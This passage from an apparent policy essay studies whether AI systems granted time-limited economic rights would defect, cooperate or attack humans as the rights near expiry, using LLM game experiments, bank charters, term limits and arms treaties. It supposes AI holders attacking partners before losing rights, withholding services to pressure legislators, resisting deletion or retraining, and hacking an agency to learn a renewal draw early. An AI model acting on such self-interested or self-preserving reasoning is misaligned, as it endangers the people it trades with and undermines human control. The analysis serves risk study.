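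When the number of rounds is known, players are again predicted to defect in every round, even if everyone can see everything. The eight models almost never cooperated in these games without gossip. When gossip was allowed, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still mostly defected, but some ordinary chat models cooperated at high rates.

Zhu and colleagues then told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely. In theory, agents can then cooperate if they can hear about one another's conduct and care enough about later rounds. The table shows how often the four reasoning models cooperated in the donation game.

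| Reasoning model | Indefinite, no gossip | Indefinite, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Together, the fixed and indefinite games provide the best evidence that an end date can change what capable AI systems do. The reasoning models defected when a known end removed the reason to protect a reputation, but they often cooperated when reputation could bring a future return. They also tended to cooperate more as Zhu and colleagues told them to give more weight to later rewards.

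The evidence comes from agents told to maximise their own rewards, and some of the prompts also explained backward induction. It shows that models told to be selfish can act on that reasoning, but not that they would adopt selfish goals unprompted. However, an AI holder's owner could easily give it an order to be selfish, and a firm might get the same effect without an explicit order by training systems to earn as much as possible.

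### A test with a hidden last round

An experiment can measure last-round behaviour only if the players know which round is the last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that one of their own experiments did not meet this requirement. In that experiment, seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the goods game and could exchange promises.

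In the first release of their paper, in March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the games as ending at random between rounds 7 and 15, with a known upper limit. They therefore compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. When they checked the records, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompts had given the current round but nothing about when the game would end. The models had no known last round to reason backwards from, so the researchers withdrew the comparison.

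A second mistake made cooperation appear to unravel. The experimenters had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some models reached this limit during hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In the uncorrected records, the overall cooperation rate declined to 76%. Excluding the empty answers, it was 94.5% in the first two rounds and still 89.5% over the last five.

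Without the correction, a reader could have drawn two opposite conclusions from the same data, both wrong. The cooperation in round fifteen would have looked like a refusal to defect at the end, and the downward slope would have looked like backward induction.

### Values, habit or a failure to reason?

Affonso suggests that Claude may cooperate in the last round because it values cooperation for its own sake, but also accepts that Claude may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

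In round ten, the last round, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. Seeing this doesn't require backward induction, so failing to reason backwards cannot by itself explain cooperation there. A model that cooperates in that round either missed this comparison or based its choice on something besides points.

Claude Opus 4.6 probably noticed the comparison. Affonso also tested the models on games that reward several steps of reasoning about other players. Scores on these games varied much less between models than cooperation did, and no developer's models had a consistent advantage. In the models' written explanations, Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 times and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times. Gemini's vocabulary changed with its behaviour, from trust and reputation through round nine to strategy and defection in round ten.

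Word counts are weak evidence of values, however, because a model that has learned to use fairness words in any social dilemma would produce the same counts. Claude 3.5 went from 38% cooperation to 100% in an identical game when the wording changed, and a commitment to fairness should not depend on whether the prompt uses the phrase "one round" or "no chance of a second". Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that wording also affected GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed 8% of the time under one description of a bidding-style game and about 66% under two others, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three.

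Habit seems the best explanation for Qwen 2.5's behavior. Its largest version raised its contribution when others did, about as steeply as people do, so it could respond to what it learned about them, but it didn't respond to the end of the game. The habit probably came partly from training, because Teo found that versions trained to follow instructions opened with larger contributions than versions trained only to continue text.

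For Opus 4.6, a stable disposition to return favours fits the results better than confusion does, but these experiments can't separate a value from a well-learned habit. More informative tests would be easy to run:

- Ask the model what a purely selfish player would do in round ten. If it answers "defect" and then cooperates, it has understood the incentive and is acting on something else.
- Tell it that its partner is a script with no interests. A concern for the partner's welfare should then weaken, while a habit might not.
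- Describe the same game in twenty different ways. A value should survive the rewording.
- Raise the reward for cheating in the last round from 5 points to 50, then to 5,000, and see where cooperation stops.

It would matter to customers of an AI holder whether the holder cooperates out of habit or because it values cooperation. A habit learned from short games might not carry over to an unfamiliar situation such as the last week of a ten-year legal regime, but a value might, unless the holder had other values that its savings could serve better.

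### From points to property

The models in these experiments had nothing at stake, because their points bought no computing time and disappeared when the conversation ended. A model that kept its word in round ten gave up 2 points it could never have spent. An AI whose economic rights are about to expire might be choosing between paying a supplier and keeping a million dollars' worth of processors.

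The games also leave out the stakes that make a legal expiry date dangerous. Nothing happened to the players after round ten, but an AI might lose its savings and face deletion when its rights expire, and it would know this years ahead. A model that is generous when it has nothing to lose may behave differently when the end threatens everything it is trying to achieve. Conversely, a model that defects in toy games might stay honest if a good record protected it after the expiry date.

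A legislature setting an expiry date ten years ahead could not know how the AI holders of that time would behave. Among OpenAI's small models, average cooperation in Affonso's games fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Last-round behaviour can also shift between neighbouring versions. Claude Sonnet went from 32% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

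The average defection rate is useful for ordinary trade. If 10% of AI holders cheated on their last delivery, customers could pay less to allow for the loss, or insure against it. The average is less useful for attacks, because even one might be disastrous. If each of a thousand AI holders independently had a 1% chance of attacking on the last day, the chance of at least one attack would be more than 99.99%. If the holders were copies of one model, their choices would not be independent, and they might all attack together.

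Samples of this size cannot rule out such small risks. Even if a model had cooperated in the last round of all 72 games, its true defection rate could still be as high as about 4%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 games without a defection, and those games would need to resemble the real last day closely enough for the result to carry over.

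## What happened when charters, offices and treaties neared a fixed end?

Governments have often granted powers that expired on a date everyone knew in advance, and the holders had far more at stake than points in a laboratory game. The closest historical parallel to an AI with economic rights is a chartered company, a non-human entity that can own property, make contracts and sue only because a law allows it. If that law had a time limit, the company's owners, customers and rivals could all tell how many years were left.

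### The Bank of England's nine renewals

Parliament founded the Bank of England in 1694 to help pay for a war against France. The Bank's shareholders lent the government £1.2 million at 8% and received a charter guaranteed for eleven years. After that, Parliament could end the charter by giving a year's notice and repaying the loan. Broz and Grossman (2003), in *Paying for Privilege*, studied the nine renewals that followed, up to 1844.

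| Renewed in | Years left before Parliament could end the charter | Main financial terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1697 | 8 | The Bank raises £1 million of new capital, mostly by taking in government debt that was trading at a 40% discount |
| 1708 | 1 | The Bank lends £400,000 without interest |
| 1713 | 19 | The Bank circulates £1.2 million of government bills |
| 1742 | 0 | The Bank lends £1.6 million without interest |
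| 1764 | 0 | The Bank pays a fee of £110,000 and lends £1 million at 3% |
| 1781 | 5 | The Bank lends £2 million at 3% for three years |
| 1800 | 12 | The Bank lends £3 million without interest for six years |
| 1833 | 0 | The government repays a quarter of its debt to the Bank |
| 1844 | 11 | None; Parliament reorganises the Bank |

The median renewal came five years before the charter expired. Parliament waited until the last year or so only four times, and Broz and Grossman do not report that either side used those last months to cheat the other. The Bank's share price tended to fall before a renewal and recover afterwards, which suggests that investors worried about the expiry date, but the changes were not large.

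Parliament did charge for renewal, as a legislature might charge AI holders. At 5% interest, the free loan of 1800 would have been worth £150,000 a year to the government, or £900,000 over six years. But the Bank could also exploit the government's needs. In 1781, Britain was fighting in America, and the prime minister, Lord North, wanted cheap money to pay off naval debt. North put the public's gain from the deal at £300,000 to £500,000. George Savile, a member of Parliament, objected that the government was selling monopoly profits worth several million pounds for £150,000. He argued that the government could wait for peace and get a better price, since the charter had five years left. The Commons approved the deal by 109 votes to 30.

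Broz and Grossman find the same pattern statistically. A larger budget deficit made a renewal more likely in any given year. So did a recent rise in the Bank's share price, from which Parliament could infer that the monopoly was worth more than it had thought. By their estimate, a typical wartime deficit roughly doubled the chance of renewal compared with an average year. They describe this as a 50% increase, but the ratio they calculate, 0.497, is the chance in an average year divided by the chance in a wartime year. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only nine renewals, and the model fits the later charters poorly.

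A government short of money could likewise sell rich holders of AI rights an early extension, years before the safety check that the expiry date was meant to force.

In 1695, a year after granting the Bank of England's charter and ten years before it could end that charter, Parliament chartered a rival, the Land Bank. This was the clearest piece of opportunism in the Bank of England's early history, and it had nothing to do with an approaching end date. The Land Bank never opened because its promoters could not raise the capital. In the 1697 renewal, the Bank of England obtained a promise that Parliament would allow no other bank, and in 1708 it obtained a ban on banking by associations of more than six people.

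The Bank of England is weaker evidence about a fixed sunset than it first appears, because its charter continued if Parliament did nothing on the appointed date. Ending it required a decision, a year's notice and the repayment of a large debt, and the government would also have lost its best lender. *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state* (O'Brien and Palma, 2022) describes how much credit the Bank extended to the British state. Under a fixed sunset, AI holders' rights would end if the legislature did nothing, and the legislature would owe them nothing.

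### Twenty years for the Second Bank of the United States

In 1816 Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a charter that would lapse after twenty years unless it was renewed. An earlier national bank had lost its charter in 1811, also after twenty years, so nobody could take renewal for granted. The Second Bank held the federal government's money, and the government owned a fifth of its shares. By 1828 the bank was the largest corporation in the country, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of today's US central bank.

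The bank also restrained other banks. Hammond (1947), in *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States*, explains that the bank collected the paper money smaller banks had issued and presented it for payment in gold or silver. A bank that had issued too much could not pay, so the practice discouraged reckless lending.

For most of its life, the bank shows little sign of unravelling. *Economic perspective on the political history of the Second Bank* (Green, 2003) treats American banking in these years as a repeated game. In the example, a bank that lends too much gains 1 unit at first, but if its competitor then does the same, each loses 1 unit in every later period. Restraint therefore pays if a bank values a unit of profit in the next period at more than half a unit now. Green suggests that the bank's branches and the smaller banks lent too much in 1817 and 1818, then settled into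 restraint from 1819 to 1832, with short lapses in 1828 and 1832.

Green's model has no last period, but the charter had an expiry date. Under strict backward induction, there would have been no restraint from the start, yet lending became more careful as that date approached. This may be partly because the smaller banks expected to outlive the charter, and many people probably expected Congress to renew it. Green considers the evidence for the shift to restraint favourable but not conclusive.

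The breakdown began as a quarrel over renewal. President Andrew Jackson criticised the bank in December 1829, more than six years before its charter was due to end. Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, grew impatient with private negotiation and asked Congress to renew the charter early. Congress passed the bill, but Jackson vetoed it in July 1832, when the charter still had three years and eight months to run. That autumn Jackson won re-election by a large margin, with the bank as the leading issue.

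Morrison (2015), in *This Means (Bank) War!*, argues that Jackson and Biddle very nearly avoided their fight over the bank. They had agreed on reforms that both preferred to a fight, but Jackson came to believe that no reform could stop the bank from growing more dominant. Morrison compares the veto to a preventive war. Humans who feared that AI holders would keep growing more dominant could likewise end their rights, even if both sides would gain from a revised bargain.

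In September 1833, Jackson moved against the bank again rather than wait for its charter to expire in 1836. He ordered the Treasury to place federal revenue in selected state banks instead. The Lehrman Institute's *Andrew Jackson, Banks, and the Panic of 1837* calls this retaliation against the bank. *Removal of Deposits*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a more strategic motive, which is that Jackson feared the bank would use its financial power to force another attempt at renewal.

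### Did Biddle defect, retaliate or take precautions?

Over the following winter, the bank cut its lending, and merchants ran short of money. *The Celebrated Bank War*, from the University of Texas at Austin, presents the cuts as Biddle's response to the loss of the deposits. Hammond concedes that there was "resentment mixed into the bank's policy" but defends most of the policy as unavoidable. The bank had to collect its loans because it had to close in two and a half years, and it had just lost its largest depositor.

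Biddle's letters partly support both accounts. On 13 August 1833, before Jackson gave the order, Biddle told the branches to stop increasing their loans and to buy only bills that would fall due sooner, so that the bank would be ready for any sudden move. This looks prudent, but in a letter two weeks earlier, printed in *Correspondence of Nicholas Biddle*, he had asked a colleague to get the state banks into the bank's debt and had promised measures that would "crush the Kitchen Cabinet", Jackson's circle of informal advisers.

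By January 1834, Biddle also wanted to put pressure on Congress. "Nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad will produce any effect in Congress," he wrote to the head of the Boston branch. If the bank relaxed, its enemies would cite the relief as proof that removing the deposits had done no harm. Biddle expected "firm restriction" to lead eventually to a new charter. In February, after a customs official and other friends pleaded for help, Biddle replied that relief must come from Congress alone.

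The bank had good reasons to reduce its lending, but these letters are hard to reconcile with a bank that was only winding up its business. Biddle prolonged the shortage to win a renewal. He hurt the bank's customers because the bank might still have a future to bargain for, whereas a player who defects in the last round does so because no future is left.

An AI holder that ran payment systems or supplied hospitals could do the same before a vote on its rights. It could decline new work without attacking anyone or breaking a contract. Jackson removed the deposits because he feared the bank would use its power this way, and the removal gave Biddle both an excuse and a motive to do so. Legislators who restricted AI holders early for similar reasons might provoke the conduct they were trying to prevent.

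The pressure failed, and Congress never renewed the charter. Daniel Webster, a senator who favoured renewal, worried that the administration was using the cuts to stir up opinion against the bank.

### A way around the expiry date

In February 1836, two weeks before its federal charter expired, the bank obtained a new one from Pennsylvania. It had other offers, and an ally in Baltimore reported that Maryland would probably grant a thirty-year charter for $100,000 a year. But Ohio's legislature passed a law to keep the bank's branches out.

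The expiry of the federal charter therefore ended the bank's role as a national institution but not its legal existence. AI systems could likewise keep a legal existence after a federal sunset on their rights if a state such as Delaware offered them a company form of their own. Continuing the bank did not help its shareholders, as it stopped paying its obligations in 1839 and went into liquidation in 1841. Hammond thinks Biddle should have resigned after losing the deposits and let the bank close while it was sound.

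Expiry also threatened the bank's owners less than it would threaten an AI holder that could lose its savings or be deleted. Shareholders would have kept the bank's assets after paying its debts, and the government accepted about $7.9 million for shares with a face value of $7 million. The conflict also had other causes. Jackson distrusted paper money, and many private bankers wanted to be free of the bank's discipline. Green adds that borrowers in the South and West preferred easier credit. The charter's expiry gave these opponents a chance to destroy the bank without repealing a law.

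### Officials in their last term

There are too few bank charters for a proper statistical test, but many elected officials serve under term limits. In some US states, governors cannot run again after one or two terms. Everyone knows from the start which term will be the last, and voters can no longer punish the governor for what happens in it.

*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compares US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not, to test whether the prospect of re-election restrains politicians. Taxes and spending changed when a term limit applied, but only under Democratic governors. Besley and Case describe the result as a cycle that lowered state income whenever a limit took effect. In a working-paper version, they also found changes in minimum wages and workers' compensation rules.

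Higher taxes are an ambiguous sign of defection, since a governor might believe that the state needs them. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used a less ambiguous measure, the misappropriation of federal money. Their data came from Brazilian federal audits of municipalities chosen by public lottery. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, and those in their first term, who could still run again, misappropriated 27% less than those in their second.

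That effect is large, but mayors who could seek re-election still stole, and those in their final term did not take everything they could. Ferraz and Finan also found a bigger difference between the two groups where courts were less likely to punish corruption. A mayor who might go to prison after leaving office still has something to lose in the final term. An AI holder whose property was about to pass to its owner would be more like a mayor in a town with weak courts.

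Later research complicates the American result. In the middle of the twentieth century, governors who could not run again taxed and spent more than those who could, but the difference gradually disappeared. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* explains the change by separating two effects that simple comparisons mix together. Governors who can run again have a reason to please voters, while governors in a later term tend to be more competent, because they have experience and because voters have already chosen to keep them. One-term limits used to be more common, so many governors who could not run again were beginners. Once two-term limits became the norm, most of those governors had experience and had won re-election, and their competence offset the loss of accountability.

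With those effects separated, governors still performed worse in their last term. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and state borrowing costs were lower, when the governor could run again. The borrowing costs are especially relevant to AI holders because lenders seem to have charged more when the governor could not run again, even though the state would still exist and owe the money.

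Backward induction makes a stronger prediction than any of these studies tested. If every official misbehaves in the last term, voters gain nothing by re-electing a well-behaved one, so first-term officials have no reason to behave well either. In practice, the prospect of re-election does improve conduct, apparently because voters treat a good first term as evidence of ability or honesty that will last into the second. The same mechanism sustains cooperation in the model by Kreps and colleagues, where a customer is unsure whether its partner is an opportunist.

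Term limits may even help voters judge incumbents. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a limit makes office less valuable, so incumbents have less reason to hide their true preferences to keep it. Voters can then more easily see whom to remove. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off than no limit. A short first grant of rights might similarly reveal which AI holders behave well only when a long future depends on it. But while voters can survive one bad term, a short grant would be far too dangerous if the behaviour it revealed was an attack.

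Governors also differ from AI holders in that they keep their property and freedom when they leave office, and many go on to other careers. Their parties continue too. Besley and Case report in their working paper that the Democratic party appeared to suffer at the polls, so it had a reason to restrain its departing governors. The company behind an AI holder would have a similar reason if it hoped to sell later models, but the Democrats' experience suggests such pressure may not be enough.

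### The last weeks of the Iran snapback

A power to punish can have an expiry date too. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 let any of the six trigger a process called snapback by formally complaining of a serious breach by Iran. The old United Nations sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Snapback would expire on 18 October 2025.

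France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, 51 days before their power to do so lapsed. Because the process took 30 days, their practical deadline for starting it was 18 September, only three weeks later. They had offered to postpone the expiry date if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed in the Security Council on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day, New York time. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

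The expiry date best explains why the three European governments triggered snapback when they did, though it does not explain their dispute with Iran. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019, the year after the United States withdrew from it, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. But the Europeans could have made a case for snapback years earlier. While they could still use it later, the threat gave them some influence over Iran, and carrying it out would have ended that influence. Once the power was about to lapse, waiting any longer meant losing it without having used it.

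Iran remained a sovereign state with its own territory and army, so it was not much like an AI holder. An AI holder would be more like a creditor. It might forgive a late payment in 2030 but sue over the same delay in early 2036, because its right to sue would end that December. Humans could do the same if the law let them suspend or fine AI holders only while the rights lasted. They might use those powers against borderline offenders in the last months, and AI holders would expect this.

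In this pattern, the holder of an expiring threat usually does better to wait, so conflict gathers just before the deadline instead of moving back towards the first day, as it does in unravelling. The legal process determines how long before the deadline this happens.

### New START runs out

New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five more. The two governments extended it for the full five years in 2021, just before it would have lapsed. From then on, both knew it would end on 5 February 2026 unless they negotiated a replacement. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, had agreed in 1995 to extend that treaty indefinitely.

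Mutual verification under New START broke down long before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, almost three years before the expiry, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data. Russia still said it would respect the warhead limits until the treaty ended.

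Russia moved first, but the end date does little to explain what it did. Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine, which Russia had invaded a year earlier, and the same dispute could have halted inspections under a permanent treaty. The approaching end date probably had more effect on the negotiations. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments never formally agreed to this, and the treaty lapsed on schedule. President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Later that February, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

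Although both countries knew when the treaty would end, neither raced past its limits at once, because their rivalry continued after it expired. Each still had its arsenal on 6 February and could answer any build-up with one of its own. No court had ever enforced the limits, so the loss of legal force changed less than it would for a commercial contract. But each side became less certain about the other's weapons, because it had lost the right to inspect them and had to rely more on its own intelligence.

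An AI holder that its owner could retrain the next morning would have no equivalent of Russia's remaining arsenal.

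## Does an uncertain end date keep cooperation going?

The charters, terms of office and treaties all had published end dates, so everyone could plan for the last chance to use or renew them. A legislature could keep both sides from knowing the date by having AI holders' rights end at a random time.

Backward induction has to start from a round that both players know to be the last. If every round is followed by another with the same probability, say 0.9, no such round exists. The expected number of rounds left also stays at ten, counting the current one, whether the players are in round 1 or round 500. A player with a good reason to be honest at the start therefore has the same reason for as long as the game lasts.

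### How likely must another round be?

Suppose a buyer and a seller play the goods game without a court, and each plans to be honest until the other cheats and then to cheat for ever. Economists call this plan grim trigger. Write δ for the continuation probability. An honest player earns 3 now and 3 in each later round that takes place, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

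3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a continuation probability of 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating earns 14. At 0.4, honesty earns 5 and cheating earns about 5.7, so cooperation fails even though nobody knows when the game will end.

When δ is above 0.5, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who expect each other to cheat will both cheat. If a player thinks its partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to cheat in every round, δ must be at least 0.6 for grim trigger to be the better choice. Either figure is easy to reach in daily trade, because rights with an even chance of surviving each day would last only two days on average.

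### The odds that prevent an attack

An attack requires far better odds of continuing. Suppose that in Salib and Goldstein's main model both sides keep what they have earned, and neither counts anything that happens after the rights lapse. Peaceful trade is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5,000. Trade is the better choice only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,000, so the chance of ending must be no more than 0.06% a round.

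With daily rounds, that limit is about a 20% chance each year that the rights end, so they would last about four and a half years on average. Suspicion lowers the limit. A side that thinks its partner is equally likely to trade or attack will trade only if the daily chance of ending is below 0.05%, or about 17% a year.

Impatience lowers the risk of expiry that a side can tolerate while still cooperating. A side that values tomorrow's gains 0.03% less than today's will keep cooperating only if the daily chance that the rights will end is no more than about 0.03%.

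The calculation also assumes that an AI holder keeps its savings after a lapse. If its owner instead takes them and retrains the system before it can fight, each further day of trade puts at risk both the savings and the 5,000 that the holder could win by attacking. With a 0.03% daily chance of a lapse, the expected loss from waiting another day equals the 3 gained from a day's trade once the savings reach about 5,000. A holder that saved everything would have that much after roughly 1,666 days. Humans could work out that day too, so unravelling could start from it even though the rights had no fixed end. A holder that spent its earnings as it went would never reach that level of savings.

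### One draw per term

A daily lottery over legal rights would make ordinary business very difficult. A more practical law would guarantee the rights for a term and hold a lottery at the end of it.

The temptation to attack is then greatest just before the draw, when the current term has no more trade to offer. Let each term have 1,000 rounds and let *p* be the chance of renewal. A new term is worth 3,000 plus the chance of further terms, or 3,000/(1 − *p*) altogether. In the last round before a draw, peace therefore requires

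3 + *p* × 3,000/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5,000, which means *p* must be at least about 62.5%.

On the first day of a term, a 40% chance would be enough. But if both sides can foresee that peace will fail just before the draw, neither has a reason to wait until then to break it, so the law has to meet the stricter condition.

| Rounds between draws | Length of term, if trade is daily | Lowest chance of renewal that prevents an early attack | Average life of the rights at that chance |
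|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one day | 99.94% | 4.6 years |
| 365 | one year | 82.0% | 5.6 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 62.5% | 7.3 years |
| 3,650 | ten years | 31.3% | 14.6 years |

Longer terms can work with worse odds because a successful draw brings more trade. They also require a longer commitment, since the rights must last an average of at least one term plus about 1,666 rounds.

A much smaller chance of renewal is enough to keep small trades honest. In the goods game with yearly draws and daily trade, a chance of one in 366 is enough to stop a buyer from cheating the day before the draw, because cheating gains 2 points but risks losing 2 points a day for at least another year.

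These conditions cover only whether either side gains by attacking before a draw. Meeting them doesn't make it safe to lose one. A yearly draw with a nine in ten chance of renewal easily meets them, but the chance of losing at least one draw within ten years is 65%. If a loss returned both sides to the state of nature, each would then do best by attacking, so the lottery would have delayed the war to an unpredictable date.

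### How a lottery can fail

Legislators would probably want an outer limit on any grant of rights, but a maximum date restores a known last round. Suppose a random draw each year could end the rights, and they must end by 2056 at the latest. Both sides would defect on the last day if the rights survived that long, which gives them reason to defect the day before, and so on back to the first day, just as under a fixed sunset.

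Salmi shows that a privately known cap need not have this effect, but a statutory cap is public. A limit could also come from outside the statute. If everyone agreed that AI holders would have no use for human trade after 2050, the game would have a last round whatever date the lottery produced. A distant cap may do little harm to ordinary trade, since few people in experiments reason back very far from a known end. This is less reassuring about attacks, because an attack requires only one side to reason that far back.

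*Advance notice* of a lost draw creates a different problem, a known end date. Ending the rights immediately would leave contracts unfinished, so the law would probably allow some time, perhaps ninety days, to deliver goods and settle debts. Trade that depended on future business would then unravel as soon as the result was announced, and in the attack model both sides would attack that day.

The damage would not spread to the years before the draw, because nobody would yet know that the final ninety days were coming. But for anything a court can't enforce, the rights would in effect end on the day of the announcement. A rolling term has a similar problem, because it also has a notice period. Someone could also learn the result early. For example, an AI holder that broke into the agency's computers a week before the announcement could plan an attack while its trading partners still expected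 renewal.

Falling confidence in renewal can have the same effect as an approaching end date, even without a cap. Suppose terms last 1,000 rounds, the first five draws each have a 90% chance of renewal, and every later draw has a 50% chance. Peace can't last before the sixth draw, because 50% is below the 62.5% threshold. Both sides can foresee that renewal at the fifth draw would only lead to war, so they attack before that draw too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier draw, so they attack on the first day.

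If nobody foresees the decline in confidence, trade can continue until confidence falls below the threshold. An election or a frightening accident could cause that overnight. Even a side that is still confident may attack because it thinks the other side has lost confidence.

People can also lose confidence when the odds haven't changed. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots. The players knew the robots would follow grim trigger, so they had no reason to wonder about their partner's intentions. Cooperation still declined as a game went on, although the chance of another round stayed constant. Some players may have been trying to guess the last round and cheat in it.

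### What people do when the end is uncertain

In theory, people should cooperate more when the end is random than when they know when it will come. Dal Bó found that they did in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), an experiment with 390 students in Los Angeles who had a new partner in each game. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the experiment with language models. Again, games of exactly four rounds can be compared with games that had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

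Once the students had some practice, 46.2% cooperated in the first round when the end was random, compared with 34.6% when they knew when the game would end. In the fourth round, the figures were 34.6% and 10.6%. The 10.6% is close to the rate in games that lasted only one round, so the students who knew the end evidently treated the fourth round as the last.

Dal Bó also tested the threshold for the continuation probability, using two sets of payoffs. By the same formula as for the goods game, the first set requires a probability of at least 0.54 and the second 0.45. With the actual probability at 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Mutual cooperation was much more common when the probability was above the threshold, but it still didn't occur in most rounds.

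*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. The continuation probability had little effect on whether people cooperated in their first game, but the effect grew as they played more games. Applying the paper's estimates to the payoffs of the goods game gives the following percentages of people who would cooperate in the opening round.

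| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43 | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 51 | 43 | 43 |
| 90% | 58 | 63 | 75 |

A quarter of players would start a game by cheating even with plenty of practice and a 90% chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it remains attractive to players who are unsure what their partners will do. For the goods game, the relevant threshold is therefore 0.6 rather than 0.5.

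A smaller experiment found no reliable benefit from a random end. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, put 80 students in pairs, and each pair played one game of at least 22 rounds. The cooperation rate over the first 22 rounds was 41.8% when the students knew that the game would end after round 22, and 51.1% when the instructions left the end open. It was 60.0% when each further round had a one in six chance of being played, and 61.3% when the chance was five in six.

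The differences look large, but with only ten pairs in each group they could easily be due to chance. The design also made the ending less important, because all the students knew they had 22 guaranteed rounds. Those who knew the game would stop after round 22 cooperated noticeably less in the last three rounds, while the others showed no comparable drop. A later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), suggests that people may need to play several games before backward induction has much influence. Unlike Dal Bó's students, these students did not have that practice.

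Normann and Wallace also report an objection from Reinhard Selten and two colleagues, who argued that no laboratory can create an endless game because participants know the experimenter must stop eventually. In strict theory, every such game therefore has a cap. When Dal Bó asked people to estimate the length of a game with a random end, 93% gave the correct average or a lower number, so they weren't imagining it would go on for ever. They still cooperated more, which suggests that a vague and distant cap does limited damage to cooperation among people.

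*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports the most surprising result, that people can cooperate more when they know when a game will end. Players earned points continuously and could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. In games averaging 20 seconds, they cooperated 63.3% of the time when they knew the end time and 52.3% when it was random. In games averaging 60 seconds, the rates were almost equal, at 65.5% and 66.9%.

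Speed helps explain why a known end did so little harm. A player who began defecting against a cooperator typically had about a second and a half before the partner retaliated, so cheating gained very little. Cooperation still collapsed near a known end, but later as players gained experience. In the 60-second games, it broke down about 18 seconds before the end at first and 7 seconds before it in the final games. In experiments with separate rounds, practised players often defect earlier instead. Speed also seemed to matter in Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), where mutual cooperation reached about 90% in most of the continuous games but less than half that level when the same minute contained only eight moves.

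Speed alone doesn't explain why a random end did worse in the short games. Bigoni and colleagues think the random end also made the benefits of cooperation harder to learn. Some random games ended almost immediately, before a victim could retaliate, so players who had defected came out ahead and took longer to discover that cooperation usually paid better.

They checked this with games that had the same mix of lengths as the random ones, but players knew each game's length in advance. Cooperation in these games averaged 57.1%, about halfway between the other two rates. After adjusting for differences between players, they attribute about 7 of the 11.6 percentage points in cooperation separating the known and random endings to unpredictability, and the rest to the variation in length.

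Trade with AI holders could resemble either kind of experiment. If a customer pays by the minute and can stop as soon as the work stops, a known end might cause little trouble. But when a customer discovers a security flaw a year later, the trade is more like a game with long, separate rounds, where a random end should help. Cooperation may be harder than in these two-player games if many holders and customers share an arrangement. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found that cooperation fell as the number of players rose, even in continuous time.

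The evidence from language models is too inconsistent to settle which ending suits AI holders better, although the largest model Teo tested gave more when the end was uncertain. None of these experiments, with people or models, let a player end the game by attacking. Fast reactions protect a trader because the victim can respond, but a successful attack would prevent any response.

### Could a legislature bind itself to a lottery?

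An ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from repealing it. Salib and Goldstein allow for this and rely on the profits from trade to discourage repeal. A lottery, by contrast, would work only if the legislature ended trade whenever the draw required it, even though both sides wanted to continue. The legislature would naturally respond by passing the rights again the next day.

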